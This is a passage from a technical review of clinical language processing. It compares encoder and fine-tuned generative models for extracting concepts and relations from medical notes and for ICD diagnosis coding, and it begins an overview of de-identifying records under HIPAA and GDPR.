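| GatorTronLlama, LoRA | 8 billion | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.967 | 0.851 |

Average relation F1 rose from about 0.83 for the fully fine-tuned encoders to 0.898 for GatorTronLlama, but the gain varied widely between datasets. GatorTronLlama outscored the larger fully fine-tuned GatorTron by about one point on the 2018 notes and by nearly 15 on RadGraph. GatorTronLlama is Llama 3.1 with extra pretraining on clinical notes, which raised the average score by only 0.4 points.

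To test relation extraction, Peng and colleagues gave the generative models both concepts and asked whether they were related, while the encoders with classifiers classified candidate pairs. The scores therefore don't measure end-to-end extraction. Peng and colleagues report no end-to-end score, so their results don't show how many relations a hospital would lose because a model missed one of the concepts.

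The best and worst set-ups also differ in several ways. GatorTronLlama is a generative model trained with LoRA on requests and answers, while the fully fine-tuned encoders used classifiers. Results for the 9-billion-parameter GatorTron help to roughly separate these factors, because it is about as big as GatorTronLlama and was tested in both formats. Switching it from classifiers to questions, with LoRA, raised the average by about three points. GatorTronLlama scored about three points higher still.

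The switch to questions brought 6.5 of the 7.6 points gained on the 2022 notes about social history, but only 5 of nearly 15 on RadGraph. The smaller GatorTron lost two points on the 2018 relations when it was switched to questions, and also got worse at finding concepts. Peng and colleagues conclude that adjusting every parameter can still be best for a small model with enough labelled data.

The RadGraph gap may partly reflect weak encoder baselines. The dataset's developers had already reached 0.73 to 0.82 with an encoder-based model, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the fully fine-tuned encoders here. The two evaluations may have used different test reports, but a better-designed encoder would probably have narrowed the gap.

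Some mistakes depended on the type of model. An encoder that gives each token one label can't mark both "Currently unemployed" and the "unemployed" inside it. Generative models could mark overlapping concepts, but sometimes listed the same one twice. All the models often got boundaries wrong, for example by marking "severe headache" where the annotators had marked only "headache".

### Learning a new set of labels

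Peng and colleagues also tested whether training on several datasets prepares a model for a new one. They trained on three of the four datasets with relations and tested on the fourth, repeating this for each dataset. They then fine-tuned the models further on a few labelled samples from the new dataset. "Few-shot" in their paper means this extra training, not examples in a prompt. The table gives GatorTronLlama's average F1.

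| Labelled samples from the new dataset | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.360 | 0.315 |
| 5 | 0.735 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.757 | 0.712 |
| 20 | 0.781 | 0.769 |

Without the training on other datasets, the zero-shot scores were 0.016 for concepts and 0.019 for relations. Scores this low suggest that the model mostly failed to answer in the required form, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format. A zero-shot F1 of about 0.3 is still too low for clinical use. The first five samples improved the scores much more than the next 15.

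With about 20% of a new dataset's training data, the multi-task models came within 0.005 F1 of models trained on all of it. For the 2018 contest, 20% is about 60 of the 303 notes. A hospital with an unusual set of labels might need more, because the test datasets were not entirely new to the models. For example, the 2022 notes and the Florida notes both cover social circumstances, so a model tested on one had already trained on similar categories from the other.

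### An output limit that reversed the result

Han and colleagues show how much a comparison can depend on an easily overlooked setting. They compared two Japanese encoders with nine open generative models on case reports annotated with 113 categories. The categories record, among other things, whether a finding concerns the patient and whether it is present, absent or suspected. They trained all the models on the same 1,672 sentences, using QLoRA at rank 16 for the generative ones, and tested them on 433 others.

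The generative models had to write a label and the matching text for each concept. The team ran each fine-tuned model with output limits of 900 and 4,096 tokens. The higher limit was 2,600 for two models that could not handle more. Partly overlapping text counts as a match in the scores below, and scores for fine-tuned models are averages of three training runs.

| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned, 900 tokens | Fine-tuned, larger limit |
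|---|---|---|---|
| UTH-BERT (encoder) | not tested | 0.836, no output limit | 0.836, no output limit |
| NICT-BERT (encoder) | not tested | 0.841, no output limit | 0.841, no output limit |
| LLM-jp-3.1, 1.8B | 0.017 | 0.781 | 0.833 |
| LLM-jp-3.1, 13B | 0.038 | 0.819 | 0.882 |
| MedGemma, 27B | 0.337 | 0.830 | 0.908 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.273 | 0.829 | 0.914 |

With a limit of 900 tokens, all the generative models scored below both encoders. With the larger limits, the eight generative models with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 0.882 and 0.914, well above the encoders. The trained weights were the same in both tests, so a team that tried only the lower limit would have concluded that encoders were better.

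The lower limit reduced recall because some test sentences contain far more concepts than the average of about 30. Judging by the scores of Llama 3.3, each entry takes about 18 tokens, so a 900-token answer holds about 50 entries. The sentences that reached the limit had about 80 concepts each, so recall on them could not exceed about 0.63 even if every entry were correct.

On the 86 of 433 sentences where Llama 3.3's answer reached the limit and was cut off, its recall was 0.58, compared with 0.93 on the rest. Those 86 sentences contained about half of all the concepts, so overall recall was about 0.75. Precision stayed at about 0.92, since a cut-off answer leaves concepts out without adding wrong ones, and F1 was about 0.83. The long sentences were also somewhat harder, but the encoder UTH-BERT, which labels the text directly and has no answer to cut off, lost only five points of recall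 on nearly the same sentences.

Formatting problems do not explain the poor zero-shot scores. Han and colleagues also ran the models with software that restricted answers to the correct format and permitted labels, which changed F1 by between −0.014 and +0.008 for the seven models that did not write out their reasoning first. Their prompt listed 109 labels but did not explain how the annotators distinguished between similar ones.

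Fine-tuning left some clinically important errors. Med42, a 70-billion-parameter medical model, found 92% of the patient's own conditions but only 41% of those labelled as belonging to "others". In a record with a family history, such errors could attribute a mother's cancer to the patient. But not all of these labels refer to relatives, and one error involved a number in a laboratory unit conversion that the annotators had labelled "others".

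Med42 was also worse than the encoder UTH-BERT at recognising some changes in a patient's condition, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.81 for increases and 0.87 against 0.94 for improvements. It handled negation well, with an F1 of 0.95 for findings absent in the patient. The scores above don't reflect some of its boundary errors. For example, it split a phrase meaning "superficial layer of the dermis" in two and still received credit for the half with the right label. Under exact matching, the larger generative models still scored higher than the encoders, at 0.840 to 0.880 against 0.764 and 0.803.

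### Plentiful labels and unfamiliar notes

*Information Extraction from Clinical Notes* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compared encoders with Llama models on 1,588 notes, most from UT Physicians, a medical group in Texas. The rest came from MIMIC-III, the 2010 i2b2 contest and MTSamples, a public collection of sample medical reports. The task was to find medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, then link each to details such as dosage, severity or location in the body.

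The team trained the Llama models with QLoRA and used one medical version of BERT for concepts and another for relations. The table gives F1 under exact matching.

| Test notes | Training notes from that source | Concepts, BERT | Concepts, Llama 3 8B | Concepts, Llama 3 70B | Relations, BERT | Relations, Llama 3 8B | Relations, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.921 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.898 | 0.936 | 0.937 |
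| MTSamples | 96 | 0.833 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.670 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.810 | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.808 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
| i2b2 2010 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.872 | 0.703 | 0.739 | 0.744 |

When the training data included more than a thousand notes from the same source as the test notes, the larger Llama model scored only 1.1 points higher than BERT at finding concepts. On the i2b2 notes, which the models had not trained on, it led by 7.4 points. The smaller Llama model achieved most of these gains. For relation extraction, Llama's biggest lead over BERT was on MTSamples, where BERT scored only 0.670.

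Some of the i2b2 notes come from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC notes used in training, so the i2b2 test only partly shows how the models would perform at a new hospital. The relation task was also easier than full extraction in one respect, because the Llama models received each main concept already marked and only had to find its details within the same sentence.

Some of the models' apparent errors were actually mistakes by the annotators. The team checked 40 sentences from each dataset by hand and estimated an annotation error rate of 7.5%, including concepts that the models had found and the annotators had missed. These mistakes make it hard to say which model is better when their scores differ by only about a point.

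### Follow-up appointments and dates

The strongest recent result for an encoder comes from a task that requires arithmetic. Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, tested whether models could turn an instruction such as "MRI brain in two weeks" into a test and a date. GPT-4o-mini wrote their 2,000 synthetic outpatient notes from planned combinations of tests and times.

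The system uses BioBERT to mark the tests and the time phrases. A second component scores each test against every time phrase and can also link a test to none of them. Fixed rules then convert the chosen phrase into a number of days. The comparison models, a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned with LoRA and a prompted GPT-4o-mini, had to generate the final date directly.

| System | Tests alone, F1 | Test and date, F1 | Test and date for new kinds of test, F1 |
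|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT and date rules | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.992 | 0.510 | 0.567 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.963 | 0.528 | 0.532 |

The generative models nearly always named the right test but got the date right only about half the time, even after fine-tuning on 901 notes with correct dates. Llama 3, for example, turned "ten mos" into 182 days instead of 300.

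The scoring probably exaggerates the gap, however. The answer key treats a month as exactly 30 days, as do the BioBERT system's rules. For a visit on January 10, 2025, "in two months" would normally mean March 10, but the key expects March 11, which is 60 days later, so a model that gave the usual date would lose the point. Some errors were too large for this to explain, since Llama 3's dates for familiar kinds of test were off by an average of 21 days.

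The result mainly supports leaving arithmetic to ordinary code, which could also work with a generative model. Llama 3, for example, could extract "ten mos" and pass it to the same date rules. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a calculator would recover most of their system's advantage, but they did not test one. They also checked 20 real transcribed notes and found that only 19 of 48 follow-up items fitted their list of tests. A quarter were medication changes, which their system does not cover.

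### Training time and speed

LoRA has reduced the compute needed to train a large model to about that needed to train an encoder, but running the trained model still takes more compute than running an encoder. The table gives figures from two of these studies, both of which used NVIDIA A100 GPUs.

| Study | Model | Training, GPU hours | Time per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GatorTron 345M, full fine-tuning | 8 | 15 milliseconds |
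| Peng and colleagues | GatorTron 9B, full fine-tuning | 48 | 22 milliseconds |
| Peng and colleagues | GatorTron 9B, questions and LoRA | 6 | 25 milliseconds |
| Peng and colleagues | GatorTronLlama 8B, LoRA | 8 | 32 milliseconds |
| Hu, Zuo and colleagues | BERT, full fine-tuning | 97 | 1.7 seconds |
| Hu, Zuo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, QLoRA | 39 | 8.9 seconds |
| Hu, Zuo and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, QLoRA | 274 | 45 seconds |

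BERT took longer to train than the smaller Llama model because it went through the data 20 times and Llama only twice. Each pass took about five hours for BERT and 19 for Llama.

Times per note differ so much between the studies, even for encoders, that only comparisons within a study are useful. GatorTronLlama took about twice as long per note as the small GatorTron. Llama 3 8B took about five times as long as BERT, and Llama 3 70B took about 27 times as long, even with two GPUs instead of one. The gap was probably larger for the Llama 3 models partly because Hu, Zuo and colleagues had their models mark concepts by putting tags around them in the text, which takes far longer to write than a yes or no answer.

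The gap in speed can be much wider. *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports times for 5,381 non-medical examples in English and Romanian. The encoders finished in one or two seconds, while a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with QLoRA took about three and a half hours. Gemma scored higher than the best encoder by 0.5 points in English and 0.8 in Romanian.

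### When a small encoder is still the better choice

A small encoder is usually the better choice for a hospital with many labelled notes, a fixed set of labels and a lot of text to process. Hu, Zuo and colleagues also recommend BERT when labelled notes are plentiful. At the speeds they measured, processing a million notes on one GPU would take about 20 days with BERT and more than three months with Llama 3 8B. The 70B model would take about 17 months on two GPUs. More GPUs or newer software would shorten all three times, but a one-point gain in finding concepts would rarely justify the extra computing.

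Speed matters even for a single note if a doctor is waiting for the result. Encoders also still have the advantages of an adjustable threshold and answers limited to the note's own words, and their answers can't be cut off by an output limit.

A fine-tuned generative model is more attractive when labels are scarce, the notes come from an unfamiliar hospital or concepts overlap. An 8-billion-parameter model is a sensible first choice, since in Hu, Zuo and colleagues' tests the 70B version of Llama 3 scored at most two points higher than the 8B version and took about five times as long. The generative model may be needed only at the start, because staff could correct its labels on a few hundred notes and use the corrected labels to train an encoder for the rest of the archive.

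## Classifying medical documents, 2018–2026

Researchers have studied document classification mostly through diagnosis coding, where the labels are codes from the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Hospitals use the codes for billing, and health agencies use them to count illnesses. The task suits encoders because the list of labels is fixed and hospitals have years of coded notes to train on. Fine-tuned generative models now reach similar overall scores, but getting a usable probability from them is harder.

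### Thousands of codes, most of them rare

When a patient leaves a US hospital, the doctor writes a discharge summary. A professional coder then reads the record and assigns codes that help determine how much the insurer pays. Coding takes more than thirty minutes for an average US inpatient case and seven or eight minutes for one in Scotland, according to estimates cited by Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues (2026) in *A medical coding language model trained on clinical narratives*.

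The US version of ICD-9 has about 17,000 codes, while the US version of ICD-10 has about 140,000, including procedure codes. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, found 8,921 different codes in MIMIC-III, where the average discharge summary has about 1,500 words and 16 codes.

Many studies made the task easier by keeping only the 50 most common codes. Gan, Rybinski and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* that these make up only 34% of the codes assigned in MIMIC-III. No hospital stay had all its codes among the 50, and the 800 most common codes fully covered only about a fifth of stays.

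With so many rare codes, micro and macro averages can differ widely. Mullenbach and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts the 500 most common codes perfectly and never predicts any others. Its micro F1 would be 0.842 and its macro F1 0.052.

The codes used as reference answers are also unreliable. Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues cite a review of 32 studies in which the median accuracy of the main diagnosis code was 80.3%. In a British study of 50 hospital stays cited by Gan and colleagues, the coders got every code right in only 54%. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) estimate in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* that coders omitted MIMIC-III's most frequent codes from up to 35% of the cases that should have had them. Coders can also consult the whole record, but most models receive only the discharge summary, which may not contain the evidence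 for some correct codes.

### Label attention

A single phrase in a long note may be enough to justify a medical code, and each code depends on a different phrase. A classifier that compresses the whole note into one vector can easily lose these phrases. CAML, a model by Mullenbach and colleagues, uses label attention to create a separate vector of the note for each code.

CAML is older than BERT and uses a convolutional network, which slides a window of ten words along the note and produces a vector h_n at each position n. Every code ℓ has its own learned vector u_ℓ. The model compares u_ℓ with each position and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

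α_ℓ,n = exp(u_ℓ · h_n) / Σ_m exp(u_ℓ · h_m)

The weights determine how much each position contributes to the code's summary, v_ℓ, from which the model computes the code's probability:

v_ℓ = Σ_n α_ℓ,n h_n

ŷ_ℓ = σ(β_ℓ · v_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here β_ℓ and b_ℓ are also learned parameters for the code, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a note has only three positions, "stopped lisinopril", "because of cough" and "started losartan", and their scores for the high blood pressure code are 1, 0 and 2. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 7.39, so the weights are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The summary for this code comes mostly from the two blood pressure drugs. The code for cough has a different u_ℓ, so its largest weight could be on the middle position.

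Since a note can have many codes, training treats each one as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_ℓ equal to 1 if the coder assigned code ℓ and 0 otherwise, the loss for a note is

L = −Σ_ℓ [y_ℓ log ŷ_ℓ + (1 − y_ℓ) log(1 − ŷ_ℓ)]

On MIMIC-III, CAML had a micro F1 of 0.539 and a macro F1 of 0.088, compared with 0.419 and 0.042 for a convolutional network without label attention. Mullenbach and colleagues also tried to improve predictions for rare codes by pulling their parameters towards those of codes with similar written descriptions, but this lowered the micro F1 slightly, to 0.529.

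### Notes longer than 512 tokens

BERT-style encoders at first did worse at medical coding than networks like CAML. In *PLM-ICD*, Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022) investigated why. An average MIMIC-III summary is about 2,000 tokens long, roughly four times what BERT can process at once. When the input was cut from 4,000 words to 512, the micro F1 of LAAT, an older network with label attention, fell from 57.5% to 47.3%.

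However, giving BERT the whole note in pieces raised its score only slightly, from 38.9% on notes cut to 512 tokens to 40.9%. This method averaged one summary vector from each piece, and the average could not hold the evidence for thousands of codes.

PLM-ICD therefore combines segments with label attention. It splits the note, runs the encoder on each segment separately and joins the resulting token vectors into one long matrix, H. Label attention then works across the entire note:

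A = softmax(W tanh(VH)), D = HAᵀ, p_i = σ(L_i · D_i)

V and W are learned matrices, and row i of A holds the weights for code i. D_i is that code's summary of the note, and L_i is a learned vector that has the same role as β in CAML.

Splitting also reduces computation, because an encoder compares every token with every other token in its input. A 2,000-token note would need about 4 million comparisons per layer if processed whole, but needs about 260,000 in segments of 128 tokens. However, the encoder cannot connect words in different segments. If the heading "Family history" ends one segment and "breast cancer at 52" begins the next, nothing in the second segment shows that the cancer was a relative's.

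Gomes, Coutinho and Martins (2024), in *Accurate and Well-Calibrated ICD Code Assignment Through Attention Over Diverse Label Embeddings*, reduce this problem by letting neighbouring segments of 512 tokens overlap by 255. Their system scores each code in every segment and keeps the highest score, on the reasoning that one clear mention justifies a code. One misread passage can therefore add a wrong code. As an alternative, they tried a version of GatorTron that accepts 8,192 tokens at once because each token attends mainly to its neighbours.

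Label attention seems to explain each code, since its weights show which words counted most. A physician who rated CAML's highlighted snippets found many of them informative. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) applied a stricter test, comparing highlights with 2,269 passages that people had marked as evidence. PLM-ICD highlighted more than 65,000 passages, of which 172 matched exactly. Google's Gemini 2 Flash proposed 4,726, of which 754 matched. Exact matching penalizes a method that highlights scattered words, but a coder using PLM-ICD's highlights would still have to sift through a great deal of irrelevant text.

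### Faults in the earlier scores

By 2023 the published scores had become difficult to compare. Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) retrained the leading models under identical conditions in *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*. They found that some had scored poorly only because of bad settings, and that the usual split between training and test notes represented many codes badly. They made a new split that spreads the codes more evenly.

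They also corrected the macro F1, which roughly doubled it. The usual calculation averaged over all the codes in the collection, including those that never occur in the test notes, which counted as zero whatever the system predicted. If half the codes are missing from the test notes, even a perfect system scores only 0.5.

Another fault was that many studies assigned a code whenever its probability exceeded 0.5, without checking whether a different cut-off would work better. Most models improved noticeably when Edin, Junge and colleagues chose the cut-off using separate validation notes.

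PLM-ICD performed best in the new comparison, but *Can GPT-3.5 Generate and Code Discharge Summaries?* (2024) reports much lower scores after retraining it and notes that the model's results can depend on the random numbers used to start training. All the models had trouble with rare codes. Document length had little effect, and cutting notes from 4,000 words to 2,500 made almost no difference. Most summaries are shorter than 2,500 words, so this is consistent with the earlier losses at 512 words.

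Gan and colleagues point out that AUROC makes models look better at this task than they are. PLM-ICD's macro AUROC was above 95% on all three datasets, but its mean average precision, which drops when wrong codes rank above right ones, stayed below 70%. None of the six retrained models got every code right for more than 1.1% of hospital stays.

Gan and colleagues conclude that PLM-ICD is at best about half as accurate as an average human coder. Part of that gap comes from how they measure accuracy. They divide the number of codes that both the model and the coder chose by the number that either one chose, which gives 42% on MIMIC-IV's newer codes, compared with an F1 of 58.5%. The human figure, a median of 83.2%, comes from studies that define accuracy in different ways and include patients whose records are easier to code than those of intensive care patients.

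Most evaluations also ignore the order of the codes, although the main diagnosis has the greatest effect on payment. In *LTR-ICD* (2025), a model trained to rank codes by importance put the correct main diagnosis first for about 47% of summaries, compared with about 20% for PLM-ICD. PLM-ICD's probabilities estimate whether each code applies, so an obvious case of diabetes may rank above the stroke that led to the patient's admission.

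### Diagnoses that coders left out

Edin, Balaganeshan and colleagues trained an encoder with a form of label attention on the records of 1.8 million patients in eastern Denmark, far more data than MIMIC contains. The records covered nearly every specialty, and the team tested the encoder on another 270,000 patients. Two of the team, including the lead author, work at Corti, which sells AI for healthcare.

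The model predicted broad disease categories, such as obesity, with a micro F1 of 71.8%. Its predictions matched the coders' categories exactly in 54.6% of cases. This rate is much higher than on MIMIC, but the categories are broader and the records include outpatients. With a training set of one million patients, the F1 was 70.1% for categories and 54.6% for the most detailed codes.

More data helped the rare categories most. Increasing the training set from 50,000 patients to 1.8 million raised the macro F1 by about 22 points, from 25.6% to 47.3%, and the micro F1 by about 12 points. Even so, the model never predicted a fifth of the categories. Its agreement with the coders varied by specialty, from 91% in clinical neurophysiology, where patients usually arrive with a specific question, to 53% in child and adolescent psychiatry.

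Many disagreements between the model and the coders were the coders' omissions. The model found 61.3% of the 23,510 coded cases of hypertension at its normal threshold and 86.0% when the team lowered the threshold to 0.1. It also flagged 25,529 cases that nobody had coded. The team checked 50 of these and found an explicit mention of hypertension in 74%. Allowing for the small sample, that suggests roughly 16,000 to 22,000 uncoded patients whose notes mention the condition, all of whom count as model errors in the F1 score.

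### NYUTron and the readmission test

Some labels describe what happens to a patient after the note is written. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, built an encoder called NYUTron to predict such outcomes. They pretrained it on 7.25 million notes, totaling 4.1 billion words, about 387,144 patients at New York University's hospitals. It has 109 million parameters, about as many as the smaller BERT. The team then fine-tuned it for five tasks and tested it on notes written after the training period.

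| Task | AUROC | Lead over a model using structured data, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 94.9% | 7.4 |
| Severity of other illnesses | 89.4% | not compared |
| Insurer refuses the claim | 87.2% | 14.7 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 79.9% | 5.4 |
| Length of stay | 78.7% | 12.3 |

Testing on notes written after the training period made the evaluation more realistic. NYUTron's AUROC for readmission was 84.1% on notes from the same period as the training data, about four points higher than on the later notes. After both models were fine-tuned on the full New York data, NYUTron predicted readmission no better than a model pretrained on University of Florida notes.

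From January to April 2022, NYUTron ran inside the hospitals' record system and made a prediction each time a doctor signed a discharge note. Of 29,286 discharges, 3,271 (11.2%) led to a readmission within 30 days. NYUTron correctly predicted 2,692 of these, a recall of 82.3%, and its AUROC remained steady at 78.7%.

The model's precision was only 20.6%. It raised about 13,100 alarms, flagging 45% of all discharges. Six physicians reviewed 100 of the correct alarms and judged 27 of the readmissions preventable. If that share holds for all correct alarms, about one alarm in 18 identified a preventable readmission. Doctors did not act on the predictions in this trial, so it did not test whether the alarms would help patients.

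Low precision is normal for uncommon outcomes, even with a much better classifier. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of negative notes that a classifier correctly leaves alone. If a fraction π of notes are positive, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

If 1% of notes have the label, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a precision of 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.0495), so about 16% of the notes it flags have the label. Raising that to 50% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99%.

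Diagnosis coding involves thousands of yes-or-no decisions for each note, so even a low false-positive rate can produce many wrong codes. An average MIMIC-III discharge summary has 16 codes, which leaves about 8,900 that don't apply. A classifier with 95% specificity on each of those would add about 445 wrong codes per summary, and one with 99.9% specificity would still add about nine.

### Generative models as coders

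A generative model can code a note by writing out the codes, but early models often got the codes wrong. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave four models code descriptions and asked for the matching codes. GPT-4 did best, exactly matching 45.9% of the older US diagnosis codes and 33.9% of the newer ones, according to Healthcare IT News' *LLMs are not ready to automate clinical coding, says Mount Sinai study*. The test used no patient notes, and Mount Sinai, the health system where several of the researchers work, warned that results on real cases could be worse.

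The test mainly measured how well models had memorized strings such as "I50.21". Human coders look codes up, and later systems let the model do the same. In *Automated clinical coding using off-the-shelf large language models* (2023), GPT-4 works down the ICD hierarchy, choosing the relevant branches at each level. On a set of clinical cases translated from Spanish, this method had a higher macro F1 but a lower micro F1 than PLM-ICD, a model trained on other notes. GPT-4 often chose several near-identical codes where only one could apply.

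Other systems start with a search. De Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors*, used a search engine to find candidate codes for 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese, then asked 33 models to choose among them. Without fine-tuning, 28 models had an F1 above 0.8. However, the phrases were already separated out, and the codes came from a smaller classification designed for primary care.

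*Multimodal Dual-Encoder Retrieval for Automated ICD Coding* (2026) describes a system for coding whole patient records. Encoders retrieve a shortlist of codes, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet reorders it and gives a short reason for each code. On 2,000 MIMIC-III patients, this raised NDCG@8, a score for how well the first eight codes are ordered, from 65% to 71%, although reordering can't recover codes that the encoders missed.

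*Code Like Humans* (2025), also partly from Corti, describes language model agents that follow the official coding guidelines and can use all of ICD-10, which has more than 70,000 codes. The agents beat previous results on rare diagnoses, but fine-tuned classifiers were still better on frequent ones. Agents can read the descriptions of codes that encoders can't learn for lack of training examples.

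In the same paper, PLM-ICD had a micro F1 of 0.55 on discharge summaries and 0.15 on radiology reports. A coding model that works on summaries may therefore be nearly useless on a report about a single scan. The result is weak evidence of how well models handle simpler radiology labelling, such as flagging reports that mention a collapsed lung, which needs a handful of labels instead of thousands.

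Fine-tuning gives generative models their best overall scores. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ICD Codes*, fine-tuned small Qwen and Gemma models and restricted their output to valid codes. They also replaced the official codes with semantic IDs, which reflect medical meaning. An embedding model turns each code's description and synonyms into a vector, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into three levels of nested groups. Acute systolic heart failure becomes 40-109-0 and acute diastolic heart failure becomes 40-109-1, so the model writes the same first two numbers for both.

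The table compares their results on MIMIC-IV's ICD-10 codes with those from the re-evaluation by Edin, Junge and colleagues, as listed in HyperAI's *Medical Code Prediction On Mimic Iv Icd 10*.

| Model | Type | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiResCNN | Convolutional network | 56.9% | 21.1% |
| LAAT | Recurrent network | 57.9% | 20.3% |
| PLM-ICD | Encoder | 58.5% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, official codes | Generative | 53.4% | 6.3% |
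| Qwen3 0.6B, semantic IDs | Generative | 56.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, official codes | Generative | 58.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, semantic IDs | Generative | 59.5% | 12.2% |

Semantic IDs helped every model, especially the smaller ones. With them, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen scored a point higher than PLM-ICD on micro F1 but far lower on macro F1. The comparison is approximate, because Cheng and colleagues kept all 16,155 diagnosis codes in their data, however rare, and did not run an encoder on the same set. Still, it suggests that a much larger generative model brings little or no gain on common codes. LAAT, which uses no pretrained language model, is less than two points behind the best score.

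### Getting a probability

A coding system is more useful if it gives a probability for each code, because a hospital could then accept the most probable codes automatically and send the rest to a human coder. For this to work, the probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the codes given a probability of 0.8 are right.

A hospital can also use calibrated probabilities to set the threshold for flagging a code. If a miss causes a loss M and a false alarm a loss F, flagging a code with probability p is worthwhile when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, so the threshold is F/(F + M). For a diagnosis where a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. Gan and colleagues criticise the use of one threshold for all codes, because these losses vary.

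Probabilities are also useful for counting patients. If each of 1,000 notes has a 3% chance of describing an illness, the best estimate is 30 cases, but a system that counts only notes above 50% would report none. Gomes and colleagues trained their encoder to estimate these totals as well as the individual codes, partly to improve its calibration.

Encoders with label attention produce a probability for every code in a single pass, whereas a generative model produces probabilities for tokens, which have to be multiplied to get the probability of a code. If the model gives the three parts of a semantic ID probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the code's probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. But this is the probability of writing that code next, after the codes already on the list. Calculating the probability that the code appears anywhere on the list would require a sum over every possible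 list that contains it, and there are far too many to compute.

A developer can avoid this by asking about one code at a time and converting the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into two probabilities that add up to 1. This is practical for a shortlist of 20 codes but not for 16,000, and it requires access to the model's token scores, which commercial services don't always provide. The model can instead write its confidence as a number, as Claude did when it scored the shortlisted codes. This number is ordinary generated text, so a hospital would need to check it against coded notes before treating it as a probability.

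Even a well-calibrated model estimates only how often coders assign a code, which can differ from how often patients have the condition. In the Danish records, coders often left out suicide attempts and self-harm. The encoder responded to the relevant words in the notes but still gave many of these cases a low probability, probably because similar training notes had no code. It found only 21.3% of the coded cases at the normal threshold and 64.5% at a threshold of 0.05. The lower threshold also flagged 917 uncoded cases. The team reviewed 50 of them and judged 86% to be real.

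## Removing identities from notes, 1996–2026

Much of the research described so far depended on notes from which hospitals had removed patients' identities. This removal is an extraction task in which software marks names, dates and other identifiers, then deletes or replaces them. The best tools find more than 95% of the identifiers in many tests. They still miss some in a large share of notes, and what remains can identify a patient even when every name is gone.

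### What the law counts as de-identified

HIPAA gives US hospitals two ways to de-identify records, described in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a section of the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. Under one of them, Safe Harbor, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier of the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, exact dates and places smaller than a state. The year may stay, as may the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. "Mrs Ortiz, 91, of Albany, stopped lisinopril on March 3, 2025" would become "[Name], 90 or older, of [city], stopped lisinopril in 2025". The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify someone.

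Under expert determination, a person with statistical training decides what to remove. The expert must find and document that the expected recipient has only a "very small" chance of identifying anyone, even with other information that is reasonably available. The US Department of Health and Human Services states in its *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) that there is no numerical limit, because the risk depends on who receives the data and what else they can look up. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because technology changes.

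Once a hospital has followed either route, HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts what it does with the data. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The regulation has no list of identifiers whose removal makes data anonymous. A hospital that replaces names with codes and keeps the key still holds personal data. In the United States, HIPAA lets a hospital keep such a key and treat the coded data as de-identified, provided that it doesn't disclose the key or derive the codes from patients' details.

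### From rules to encoders

Early tools, such as the Scrub system of 1996, used dictionaries of names and manually written patterns for dates and phone numbers. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) notes that such rules need little training data and are easy to change, but rules written for one system rarely suit another. The rules also fail on ambiguous clinical shorthand. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio.

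By the 2014 i2b2 contest, the strongest systems combined rules with conditional random fields, statistical models that label the words of a sentence jointly. Ten teams processed the records of diabetic patients from two large hospitals, and three teams achieved an F1 above 0.90. Ages and phone numbers were easy to find, while professions and locations were harder.

A 2016 contest showed how badly de-identification systems could transfer to a new type of note. The organisers first asked teams to run their existing software, unchanged, on psychiatric intake notes, which contain far more personal detail. The best F1 was 0.80, the fifth best 0.53 and the seventh 0.19. After training on the new notes, the winning team reached 0.91.

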